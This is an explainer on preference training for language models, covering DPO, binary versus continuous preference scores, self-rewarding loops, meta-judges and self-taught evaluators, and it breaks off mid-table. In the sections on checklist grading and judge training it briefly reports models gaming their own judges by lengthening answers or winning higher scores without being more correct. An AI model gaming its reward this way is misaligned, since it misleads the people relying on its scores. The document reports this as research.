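# Training language models on self-generated or continuous preference scores instead of binary labels

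## What a binary preference label tells a model, and what it leaves out

Preference training comes late in a language model's development. Developers have already trained the model to predict text, and usually trained it further on a set of good answers. They then collect two answers to a prompt and mark one as better. After training on many thousands of these marks, the model more often produces answers like the preferred ones.

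In the standard version, a person labels which of two answers is better, and the label records nothing else. Researchers have changed this in two ways. Some let the language model grade its own answers, which takes people out of most of the labelling. Others record how much better one answer is than the other and use that number in training. These changes are separate, though they are easy to confuse, partly because a model that grades answers usually produces numbers. The standard method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), helps explain why they are separate.

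### Turning comparisons into scores

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy and write π_θ(y | x) for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives answer y to prompt x. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The binary label records which answer was preferred, but not by how much.

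Developers collect comparisons because people find them easy. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that preferring one of two answers is often far easier than giving each a calibrated score. Comparisons are also less noisy than ratings, according to Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*. Something still has to link a comparison to quality, and most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer a to answer b is

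P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no predictions, so comparisons can determine the scores only up to a constant shift, as Pukdee and colleagues point out. The model also cannot represent cycles, in which raters mostly prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, because no assignment of scores produces that pattern. When real preferences do not match the model, fitting it yields the closest preference probabilities it can express, with the most weight on the pairs that raters compared most often.

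### High reward, close to home

An older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), applies the Bradley-Terry model in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that outputs a score for each answer, by adjusting it until its scores predict the labels as well as possible. They then train the policy by trial and error to produce answers with high scores. During this second stage they subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed copy of the starting model, the reference model π_ref. The policy that they are looking for maximises

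average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The constant β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was fitted to, and a policy trained without the penalty can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

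### How DPO gets rid of the reward model

RLHF works, but it is laborious because it uses several networks and samples new answers throughout training. Earlier researchers had shown that the same objective has an exact solution in theory. Rafailov and colleagues realised that solving this equation for the reward makes the reward model unnecessary.

The derivation starts from the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from π, so for one prompt the objective is the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of

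log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β.

The last term equals the logarithm of exp(r/β), so it can move inside the first logarithm, where it multiplies π_ref. The product π_ref · exp(r/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all answers do not add up to one. Dividing by their total, Z(x), mends that and leaves a spare −log Z(x) outside. The quantity to minimise is now

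KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x), where π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_opt. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The smaller β is, the more strongly differences in reward affect the scaling.

Nobody can compute π_opt directly, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But take the logarithm of both sides, solve for the reward, and the result is

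r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability under the reference model. The second term is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the second term cancels, along with the hard-to-compute sum it contains.

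What remains is a formula for the preference probability that contains only the policy and the reference model. Write Δ_θ, the log-ratio gap, for the log ratio of the chosen answer minus the log ratio of the rejected one:

Δ_θ = log(π_θ(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π_θ(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model the observed label then has probability σ(βΔ_θ), and the usual statistical practice of making the observed data as probable as possible gives the DPO loss for one pair:

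−log σ(βΔ_θ).

This is logistic regression, the textbook method for predicting a yes or a no, with inputs computed from the policy's probabilities. As *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) stresses, the prediction compares the two answers by the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, not by the policy's raw probability. A policy can therefore rank a pair correctly by this measure and still be more likely to write the rejected answer, if the reference model favoured that answer strongly enough.

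The gradient of this loss pushes the log probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down, though the chosen answer can still end up less likely than before. The gradient is weighted by σ(−βΔ_θ), which is large when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order and shrinks as the chosen answer's reward rises further above the rejected one's. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

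### Two pairs with the same label

Suppose a grader scores answers out of ten. In pair A, the chosen answer scores 9 and the rejected one scores 3. In pair B, the scores are 7.0 and 6.8. The score gap, written Δ_r, is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, so it is 6 for pair A and 0.2 for pair B.

Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every log ratio is zero and Δ_θ is zero for both pairs. Pairs A and B therefore have the same loss, −log σ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.693, and the same gradient weight, σ(0) = 0.5.

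Treating the scores as Bradley-Terry scores shows what they would imply, but a point on a ten-point scale may not be the right unit, so the figures only illustrate the contrast. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the reward formula gives βΔ_θ = Δ_r.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 9 and 3 | 7.0 and 6.8 |
| Score gap Δ_r | 6 | 0.2 |
| Raters who would prefer the chosen answer | 99.8% | 55% |
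| βΔ_θ at the optimum of the objective | 6 | 0.2 |
| DPO loss at the start | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| DPO gradient weight at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the objective that DPO starts from, the target for βΔ_θ is thirty times larger for pair A than for pair B, but the loss on a single label is the same function for both. This mostly affects pair B. When βΔ_θ for pair A reaches 6, the gradient weight has dropped to about 0.002, and training has almost stopped widening the gap. When βΔ_θ for pair B reaches 0.2, the most its scores justify, the weight is still 0.45, so training keeps separating two answers that are nearly as good as each other. If 45% of raters would have ordered pair B the other way, then close to half of all pairs like it will carry the opposite label, at full weight.

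Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that the DPO objective uses the direction of a preference but not its strength. *MixDPO* (2026) traces the same problem to β. Using the same β for the whole dataset amounts to assuming that every annotation reflects the same confidence, regardless of the annotator or prompt.

### Why one label per pair leads to an unlimited gap

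Binary labels can convey how strong a preference is, but only through repetition. If a hundred raters judged pair B and 55 of them preferred the first answer, the average loss would be lowest where σ(βΔ_θ) = 0.55, which means βΔ_θ ≈ 0.2. Pukdee and colleagues prove more generally that minimising this kind of loss recovers the true preference probabilities when the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the family of scores being trained is rich enough.

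Few datasets have a hundred raters per pair, and many contain only one comparison per prompt. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a lone label as a single draw from the underlying probability. The loss on one label, −log σ(βΔ_θ), keeps falling as Δ_θ grows and never reaches a minimum. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one answer always beats another in the data, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite difference in reward to match, and the optimal policy gives the losing answer zero probability however strong the KL penalty is. This can happen even when the true preference is far from certain. In the paper's example it is 0.8, and at that rate three raters would all choose the preferred answer about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

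Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proved a similar result for a whole dataset. They assumed that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the model can adjust each answer's probability separately. Every global minimum of the DPO loss then has an infinite gap on every pair, for any β above zero. A larger β can only slow the gap's growth. Fisch and colleagues concede that the assumptions are stylised, but argue that a policy with billions of parameters, trained on about one label per pair, comes closer to meeting them than one might expect.

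In practice, developers stop training long before scores become infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that the separately trained reward model in RLHF tends to underfit binary labels, which keeps its scores finite and the policy trained on them closer to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

Label smoothing and IPO both make the target finite without any new information about the answers. Label smoothing treats "chosen" as, say, 90% certain, so the best value of βΔ_θ in the logistic loss is 2.2. IPO, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, replaces the logistic loss with a squared error around a fixed target for Δ_θ. But each method sets the same target for pair A as for pair B, so the target still doesn't reflect how strong each preference is.

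### Good answers, bad answers and falling probabilities

A label also doesn't show how good either answer is, so an algorithm can't use it alone to distinguish three situations that Viano and colleagues describe. If both answers are good, the model should imitate both. If both are bad, it should learn to avoid both. Widening the gap between the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers is clearly right only if one is good and the other is poor.

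The gap between two scores also does not show whether both answers are good or both are bad. Answers scored 7.0 and 6.8 have the same gap as answers scored 2.0 and 1.8. Comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the scores, and ratings lose that information when a method receives only the difference between them. To distinguish a pair of good answers from a pair of bad ones, the training has to use the individual scores.

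The missing level matters because Δ_θ is a difference, so it can grow while both of its parts shrink. If the log probability of the chosen answer falls by 2 and that of the rejected answer falls by 12, Δ_θ rises by 10, just as it would if the first rose by 5 and the second fell by 5. *C2-DPO* (2025) explains that the loss places only one constraint on the two probabilities, and two values close to zero can satisfy it as well as any others.

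Training can lower the average log probability of the chosen answers along with the loss. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse answers.

In their simplest experiment, they used DPO to train three small and mid-sized models on one prompt at a time, with answers one token long (a token is a word or piece of a word). Each prompt gave a statement to agree or disagree with, and they averaged the results over ten prompts. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of it went to harmless variants such as a lower-case yes. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer No to Never, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and Yes was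 among the tokens that gained the most.

The same thing happened on a realistic task. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the worst displacement to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model. Removing those pairs worked better than adding a term that rewards the chosen answer directly. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier findings that DPO also tends to harm mathematical and other reasoning, where only a few answers are correct and probability taken from a correct answer can easily move to a wrong one.

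There is no general reason to expect a continuous score to prevent this displacement. Razin and colleagues analyze a broad family of losses that depend on the difference between the two log probabilities, including IPO and REBEL, a method that fits the score gap itself. Another line of work changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proves a necessary condition for such a penalty to prevent displacement at the optimum, but leaves open whether the condition is sufficient. It also reports a loss that reduces displacement in practice.

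### Who gives the signal, and in what form

Researchers have changed the loss because binary labels leave out information, and the labeller because human labels are expensive. They can make either change without the other, so methods can differ separately in who produces the preference signal and in what form the signal has when it enters the loss.

The signal can come from people, from another model or from the policy itself. The original form of DPO uses binary labels from people. Viano and colleagues also use a source outside the policy, but they add the gap between two ratings and point to datasets in which GPT-4 supplied the ratings. People can give graded signals too. Khorasani and colleagues used the strength that human annotators had recorded for each preference, though the scale had only a few steps.

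Both forms are also possible when the policy grades its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a model scored its own answers from 0 to 5. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a different scheme, where an answer's score is the log probability the policy gives it and the loss fits the difference between two such scores.

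| Source of the signal | Binary label in the loss | Continuous score in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| People or another model | Rafailov and colleagues: human comparisons, DPO loss | Viano and colleagues: a label plus the gap between ratings |
| The policy itself | Yuan and colleagues: own scores from 0 to 5, reduced to pairs for DPO | Fu and colleagues: own log probabilities, squared loss on their difference |

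A model can grade its own answers and still be trained on binary labels, which causes confusion. Yuan and colleagues sampled four answers to each prompt, had the model grade every answer three times, and averaged the grades. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, dropped the pair if the scores were equal, and trained with ordinary DPO. The scores determined which answers were used, but the loss ignored the size of the gap between them, so it treated a pair with averages of 5 and 1 the same way as a pair with averages of 3.33 and 3. Their results are therefore evidence about replacing the human grader, but they cannot show whether a loss that used the size of the gap would have done better.

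## Training a model on grades it gives its own answers

A reward model fitted to human labels stops improving once its training ends. Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University used one model to both write and grade answers, so that the grading would improve along with the answers. A model that can follow instructions can also score an answer out of five when asked. Researchers call this use of a large language model (LLM) "LLM-as-a-judge", and by 2024 many already used it to evaluate chatbots. Yuan and colleagues made it part of the training loop, with the model scoring its own answers.

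### Seed data for answering and for grading

The researchers started from the base version of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. To teach it to answer prompts, they trained it on 3,200 prompts with top-ranked answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked.

Training the model to grade answers required separate examples. Open Assistant often has several ranked answers to one prompt, but no marks out of five and no reasons for the ranking. Yuan and colleagues had a model trained on the 3,200 answers write marks and reasons, then kept these only when the marks put the answers in the same order as people had. They also discarded some examples with a mark of 4 because it was the most common. This left 1,630 grading examples for training and 541 for testing.

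They trained the raw model on both sets and called the result M1. They count this as the first of three iterations, although M1 had not yet learned from grades of its own answers. Only the last two iterations are rounds of the loop.

The grading examples mattered a great deal. Yuan and colleagues trained a second series of models without them, and most scores were 4. Answers with equal scores cannot form a pair, so the first round gave only 541 usable pairs, against 3,964 in the main experiment, and the second round gave 429 pairs, against 6,942. These models still improved, but they lagged far behind those in the main experiment.

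### One round of the loop

At the start of each round, a separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts. It sees eight examples each time, six from the seed data and two from earlier output. Filters then remove prompts that are too similar to existing ones.

The model in training then samples four answers to each prompt and grades each answer three times, because its grades vary from one attempt to the next. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades form a pair. DPO trains the model on these pairs, with β set to 0.1, and the new model writes and grades the answers in the next round.

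The training still relied partly on people and other models. People wrote the seed answers and supplied the rankings used to filter the grading examples. Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the prompts, was trained on more than a million human annotations. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, compared the current model's answers to 253 validation prompts with those from the previous checkpoint, and these comparisons helped determine when to stop training. The separate prompt writer may not be essential, since M1, M2 and M3 all wrote usable new prompts in each of 30 trials.

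### One prompt, with invented grades

Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" The main reason is that starch recrystallises faster at fridge temperatures. The model writes four answers and grades each one three times.

| Answer | Grades | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: explains the starch correctly | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 |
| B: mentions starch but explains nothing | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |
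| C: explains the starch and suggests freezing the loaf | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 |
| D: blames dry air in the fridge | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 |

The loop keeps C and D as the preference pair and discards A, B and all the scores. If training raises the log probability of C by 4 and lowers that of D by 6, then Δ_θ is 10, βΔ_θ is 1 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313.

C's lead over A is small. If one of C's 5s had been a 3, its average would have been 4.00 and A would have been chosen. That would have done little harm, since A is also correct. It would be worse if the model had learned the false story about dry air. The model might then give D the top score and be trained to repeat the mistake, with no step in the loop to catch it.

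### The wording of the judge's instructions

Under the judging instructions, the model scores an answer by adding one point at a time, up to five. An answer gets a point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements in a useful way. The fourth point is for a clear, well-organised reply in the style of an AI assistant, and the fifth is for an expert answer that fits the question and contains nothing superfluous. None of the five points explicitly requires the answer to be true. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words before it gives the total.

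Yuan and colleagues compared this additive wording with an older one that described five levels of quality and asked the model to pick one. They tested both on a model trained only on the answering examples. Its scores agreed with the human ranking on 65.1% of pairs with the additive wording and 26.6% with the older wording. The scores from the older wording also had a slight negative correlation with the human rankings. Yuan and colleagues think the older wording was harder because the model had to choose one overall level and could not easily break the task into smaller judgments. They tested only one model, and the two prompts also differ in their criteria, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other models.

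### The 2024 results

Yuan and colleagues tested the three models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. They also used MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores conversations out of ten, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| | M1 (seed data only) | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
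| MT-Bench: maths, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other subjects | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

M3's win rate was higher than those of Claude 2 (17.19%) and a 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%). When GPT-4 compared M3 directly with M2, M3 won 47.7% of the comparisons, lost 12.5% and tied the rest. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Later models again did better against a baseline trained only on the answering examples.

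However, answers more than doubled in length, and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length may have contributed to the gains but did not correct for it, so it is unclear from their results how much of the improvement was real.

The model's agreement with human rankings rose even though the new training pairs contained no grading examples. But the test used answers written by people, while in the training loop the model grades its own answers. Its top marks were also less reliable than one would expect from the agreement figures. When M3 gave an answer five out of five, people had ranked that answer first 43.2% of the time. The prompts had 2.85 answers on average, so an answer picked at random would have been ranked first about 35% of the time.

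Yuan and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on good answers alone, adding 11,254 answers with a perfect score to the seed data. The resulting model won 29% of its comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%. At least in this setting, the model needed training on bad answers as well as good ones to improve.

Math scores improved little on MT-Bench and fell slightly on GSM8K. Yuan and colleagues suggested that the method mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and that the Open Assistant prompts contained too little reasoning. They called their results preliminary because they had tried only one model and stopped after M3.

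### Repeating the experiment on newer models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest replication in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They used the original method as a baseline for their own variant, running it for four rounds with seven answers to each prompt. Llama 3.1-8B's win rate rose from 5.96% to 19.69%, mostly in the first two rounds. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 8.73% to 19.92%, so longer answers can't explain the whole improvement. One weakness is that GPT-4o both helped to make the grading examples and judged the final answers.

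Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results from three rounds on Mistral-7B in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The version they had trained from the raw model hardly improved. The version that already followed instructions well raised its win rate from 16.14% to 28.44%, but its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 23.52% to 26.74% after one round, then fell to 24.01%.

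Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SERL*, found no benefit on Qwen3-8B, a newer model that started with a win rate of 55%. They left out the seed training to keep outside help out of the comparison. The missing grading examples may explain the failure, or such a well-trained model may have had less to gain.

| Experiment | Model | Win rate, before and after | Length-controlled, before and after |
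|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.2-3B | 2.86% → 3.42% | 2.99% → 3.37% |
| | Llama 3.1-8B | 5.96% → 19.69% | 8.73% → 19.92% |
| | Llama 3.1-70B | 12.80% → 32.91% | 19.96% → 35.57% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.70% → 18.14% | 11.45% → 21.53% |
| | Mistral-7B | 8.45% → 27.58% | 12.72% → 25.48% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 6.35% → 7.22% | 10.65% → 10.74% |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 16.14% → 28.44% | 23.52% → 24.01% |
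| Ou and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 55.07% → 53.69% | 52.37% → 51.29% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the experiments used different judges and training data. Wang and colleagues also report each model's best round, which slightly inflates their figures. Even so, the gains in chat quality often recur when a model starts with a low win rate and is first given some grading examples. The gains are small or absent for the 3B model and Qwen3-8B.

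The two Mistral-7B results are hard to reconcile. Both groups first trained a raw model on seed data, yet one tripled its win rate and the other barely changed it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their judge was too weak. On a standard test of reward models, their model trained from raw Mistral-7B picked the better answer only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the instruction-tuned version did so about 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues used different seed data and had more answers to choose from, and either could explain the difference in results.

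It is also unclear whether a model's own grades are as good as those of a separate judge. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-grading with an outside judge, a 6-billion-parameter judge gave about the same results, but a 13-billion-parameter judge gave clearly better ones. *Grad2Reward* (2026), which converts a judge's verdict into a finer-grained reward, reports that on open-ended questions in medicine, science and research, a 1.5-billion-parameter model judging itself came close to the results from much larger judges.

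### Comparing two answers instead of grading one

Yuan and colleagues used pointwise grading, where the judge sees one answer at a time. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Ou and colleagues argue that this is easier for both people and models, because the judge doesn't need a stable sense of what a score of 4 means. Pairwise judging can also separate two answers that would both have received a 4.

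In the SERL method, Qwen3-8B writes four answers and compares each of the six possible pairs four times. Each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. SERL swaps the order of the two answers in half of the comparisons, because without the swap the model came to favour whichever answer was second. SERL also counts only comparisons between answers of similar length, and gives shorter winners a larger reward.

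SERL, which also trains the model to judge more consistently, raised the length-controlled win rate from 52.37% to 59.90%. Without the consistency training, the rate rose only to 54.50%. Ou and colleagues also tested a simpler method, online DPO with the model's own comparisons, which reached 54.07%, compared with 51.29% for pointwise self-grading. Pairwise judging seems to help by two or three points here, though the training methods also differed in other ways.

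In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) found a larger advantage when they made the comparison more specific. Their tasks include recognising sentiment, humour and intention, where answers can't be checked mechanically. They adapted Yuan and colleagues' method to train Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning on its own direct judgments. Scores rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points on three benchmarks and fell by 2.7 on the fourth.

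In their own method, the model takes two rival answers and lists evidence that would favour one over the other. If a speaker says "nice job", for example, a tone that contradicts the words would favour sarcasm over praise. A fixed copy of the original model then checks whether the evidence is present. This raised scores on all four benchmarks, by 3.2 to 30.7 points. The gain came from asking the same model better questions, since no stronger model helped with the judging.

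### Judging each step of a solution

A single grade is especially crude for a long mathematical solution, where one bad line can invalidate everything after it. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the model compare individual steps instead. The model writes six candidates for the next step, compares them with one another, and adds the one with the most wins to the solution. If all six are tied, it goes back a step. The best and worst candidates form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model to prefer the better one, given the problem and the steps so far.

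Before choosing this design, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge of mathematical reasoning. Its agreement with people was 0.88 when it compared two steps and 0.32 when it scored whole solutions. The test changed both the task, from scoring to comparing, and the unit, from whole solutions to steps, so it doesn't show which change made the judge more reliable.

They then trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math for three rounds and averaged the accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

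| Model and method | After seed training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole-answer grades | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 7B, step comparisons | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 72B, whole-answer grades | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| 72B, step comparisons | 55.9% | 60.6% |

The step-by-step method did better at both sizes, but these averages give a lot of weight to two very small tests. One question is worth 3.3 points on one test and 2.5 on the other. For the 72B model, about four fifths of the improvement from step comparisons came from eight extra correct answers on those two tests. On MATH, a much larger benchmark, its accuracy rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%. The 7B model's gains were spread more evenly, and its accuracy on MATH rose from 69.5% to 73.3%.

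The method also needed more outside help than the original. OpenAI's o1 model divided the 28,889 seed solutions into steps and wrote the judgments for the grading examples. A separate reward model, trained on a public dataset of labelled reasoning steps, selected the steps for those examples.

### Grading against a checklist

Giving the judge a detailed checklist for each question can also make pointwise grading easier. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue et al., 2025) does this with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians prepared marking criteria, about 11 per conversation. Qwen3-32B decided whether its own answer met each criterion, and the points the answer earned became the reward for reinforcement learning.

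The model trained on its own grades scored 0.500 on the benchmark's hardest questions, up from 0.147 before training, with GPT-4.1 as the final grader. A model trained on grades from a fixed copy of Qwen3-32B reached 0.446, so letting the grader change during training did no harm here. The self-grading model was a lenient grader at first, scoring the untrained model's answers at 0.288, compared with GPT-4.1's 0.147. This leniency does not necessarily weaken the training signal, because this kind of reinforcement learning uses only an answer's score relative to other answers to the same question.

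Ye and colleagues found that the answers became more complete but also longer and harder to read. The judge graded answers using the physicians' criteria, but the model could still earn points by saying more. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) examines a more serious version of this problem, where a model learns to get higher scores from its own judge without getting more answers right.

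## Training the judge along with the answers

Yuan and colleagues' loop trains a model on pairs of answers but never on new judgments. Their model's grading improved as a side effect, but the method does not ensure this. If the answers improve and the grading does not, the grades may stop separating good answers from better ones, or the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Training the judge directly requires some way to tell a good judgment from a bad one. Self-rewarding was meant to reduce the need for human labels, so researchers have tried several substitutes: the model's evaluations of its own judgments, answer pairs built so that the better one is known in advance, agreement with the model's earlier judgments, and problems whose solutions a program can check. Some researchers tested only the judging, so their results don't show whether the improved judge would lead to better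 answers.

### A model that judges its own judgments

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu and colleagues (2024) used one model to answer prompts, grade the answers, and compare its own judgments to decide which was more accurate. They call the model in this third role the meta-judge. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples, then ran four rounds of 5,000 prompts each.

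In each round the model writes seven answers to a prompt and scores each one by averaging 11 grades, using Yuan and colleagues' five-point instructions. To keep the answers from growing longer, Wu and colleagues changed the rule that pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. They treat all answers with scores near the top as equally good and choose the shortest. They treat all answers near the bottom as equally bad and reject the longest. A setting ρ, between 0 and 1, fixes the width of the two bands:

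- top band: from (1 − ρ) · S_max + ρ · S_min up to S_max
- bottom band: from S_min up to (1 − ρ) · S_min + ρ · S_max

Suppose the best answer scores 4.8, the worst scores 3.8, and ρ is 0.3. The top band starts at 4.5 and the bottom band ends at 4.1. The rule would select a 1,500-character answer that scored 4.6 over a 2,400-character answer that scored 4.8. When ρ is 0, the rule is the same as the original.

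Training the judge also requires preference pairs. For each prompt, Wu and colleagues take the answer whose 11 grades vary the most, because the judge is least certain about it. The meta-judge receives the prompt, the answer, the grading instructions and two of the judgments, and picks the more accurate judgment. It compares every pair of judgments in both orders, which can take 110 comparisons for a single answer.

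The meta-judge, like SERL's judge, can favour one position, so a win from that position counts for less. If the judgment shown first wins 70% of the time, a win from the first position counts as 0.3 and a win from the second as 0.7. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these weighted wins gives each judgment a score. The highest- and lowest-scoring judgments form a pair, unless the highest-scoring one is too long. DPO then trains the model on the answer pairs and the judgment pairs together.

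Wu and colleagues compared this method with a self-rewarding loop that had length control but no judgment pairs. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the judge's agreement with human rankings of Open Assistant answers.

| | Win rate, answer pairs only | Win rate, with judgment pairs | Agreement, answer pairs only | Agreement, with judgment pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
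| Before round 1 | 25.47% | 25.47% | 63.20% | 63.20% |
| Round 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% | 63.04% | 57.73% |
| Round 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% | 64.14% | 66.64% |
| Round 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% | 60.23% | 63.35% |
| Round 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% | 61.48% | 62.96% |

The original Llama model had a win rate of 22.92%, so the full method added 16.5 points. The average answer grew only from 1,899 to 2,003 characters. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the score rose from 20.6% to 29.1%. The loop without judgment pairs reached 27.3%. Each of these scores has a margin of error of about two points.

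The answers clearly improved, but it is harder to say how much the judge training contributed. The simpler loop accounts for 12.6 of the 16.5 points gained. Wu and colleagues used judgment pairs only in the first two rounds. The full method's lead had shrunk to 0.6 points after round 3, then grew to 4 points in round 4, when both versions trained on answers alone. The two versions also used different values of ρ from round 2 onwards, but this probably doesn't explain the larger lead in round 4, since raising ρ in that round took the simpler loop only from 35.49% to 35.83%.

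The evidence for better judging is weaker. The judge's agreement with people peaked after round 2 and ended at 62.96%, close to the original Llama model's 62.81%. Wu and colleagues think this is because the judge trained on model-written answers, which differ from the human-written ones in the test. But the gain was also small on 170 pairs of answers that the original Llama model had written. The final judge agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of these pairs, compared with 56.0% for the original model and 53.0% for the simpler loop.

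The meta-judge's biases were part of the problem. When two judgments gave different grades, it initially picked the one with the higher grade 63% of the time. After one round of training, it did so 98% of the time. When the grades were equal, the share of cases in which it picked the first judgment rose from 48% to 88%. The judge's grades rose in turn. Its average for the same kind of answers went from 4.1 to over 4.7 in two rounds, leaving little room at the top of the scale. It also began to give grades such as 4.75, although the instructions called for whole points. The same model was answering, judging and checking the judgments, so nothing outside it could correct these biases.

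### Answer pairs with a known winner

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to check a judge's verdict without asking a model which answer is better. A model first answers a prompt normally, then writes a similar but different prompt and a good answer to that one. The judge should prefer the first answer, because the second is well written but does not answer the original prompt.

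For the earlier question about why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, the altered prompt might ask why bread goes mouldy on the counter. A good explanation of mould would then be the losing answer. Asking the model for a bad answer to the original prompt worked less well. The resulting judge scored 80.7% on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, compared with about 84% for the judge trained using altered prompts.

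The judge sees the original prompt and the two answers in random order. It writes 15 judgments, each with reasoning and a verdict. Wang and colleagues randomly keep one of the judgments that pick the right answer, and drop the pair if none do. They fine-tune the model on these judgments, use the fine-tuned model to judge the pairs again, and repeat. A better judge gets more pairs right, so it can produce more training data for the next round.

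"Self-Taught Evaluators" trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a judge, using pairs of answers to 20,582 reasoning prompts that people had written to a chatbot. A separate model, Mixtral, wrote the answers and the first set of judgments, so the judge did not learn only from its own outputs.

| Judging test | Before | After five rounds |
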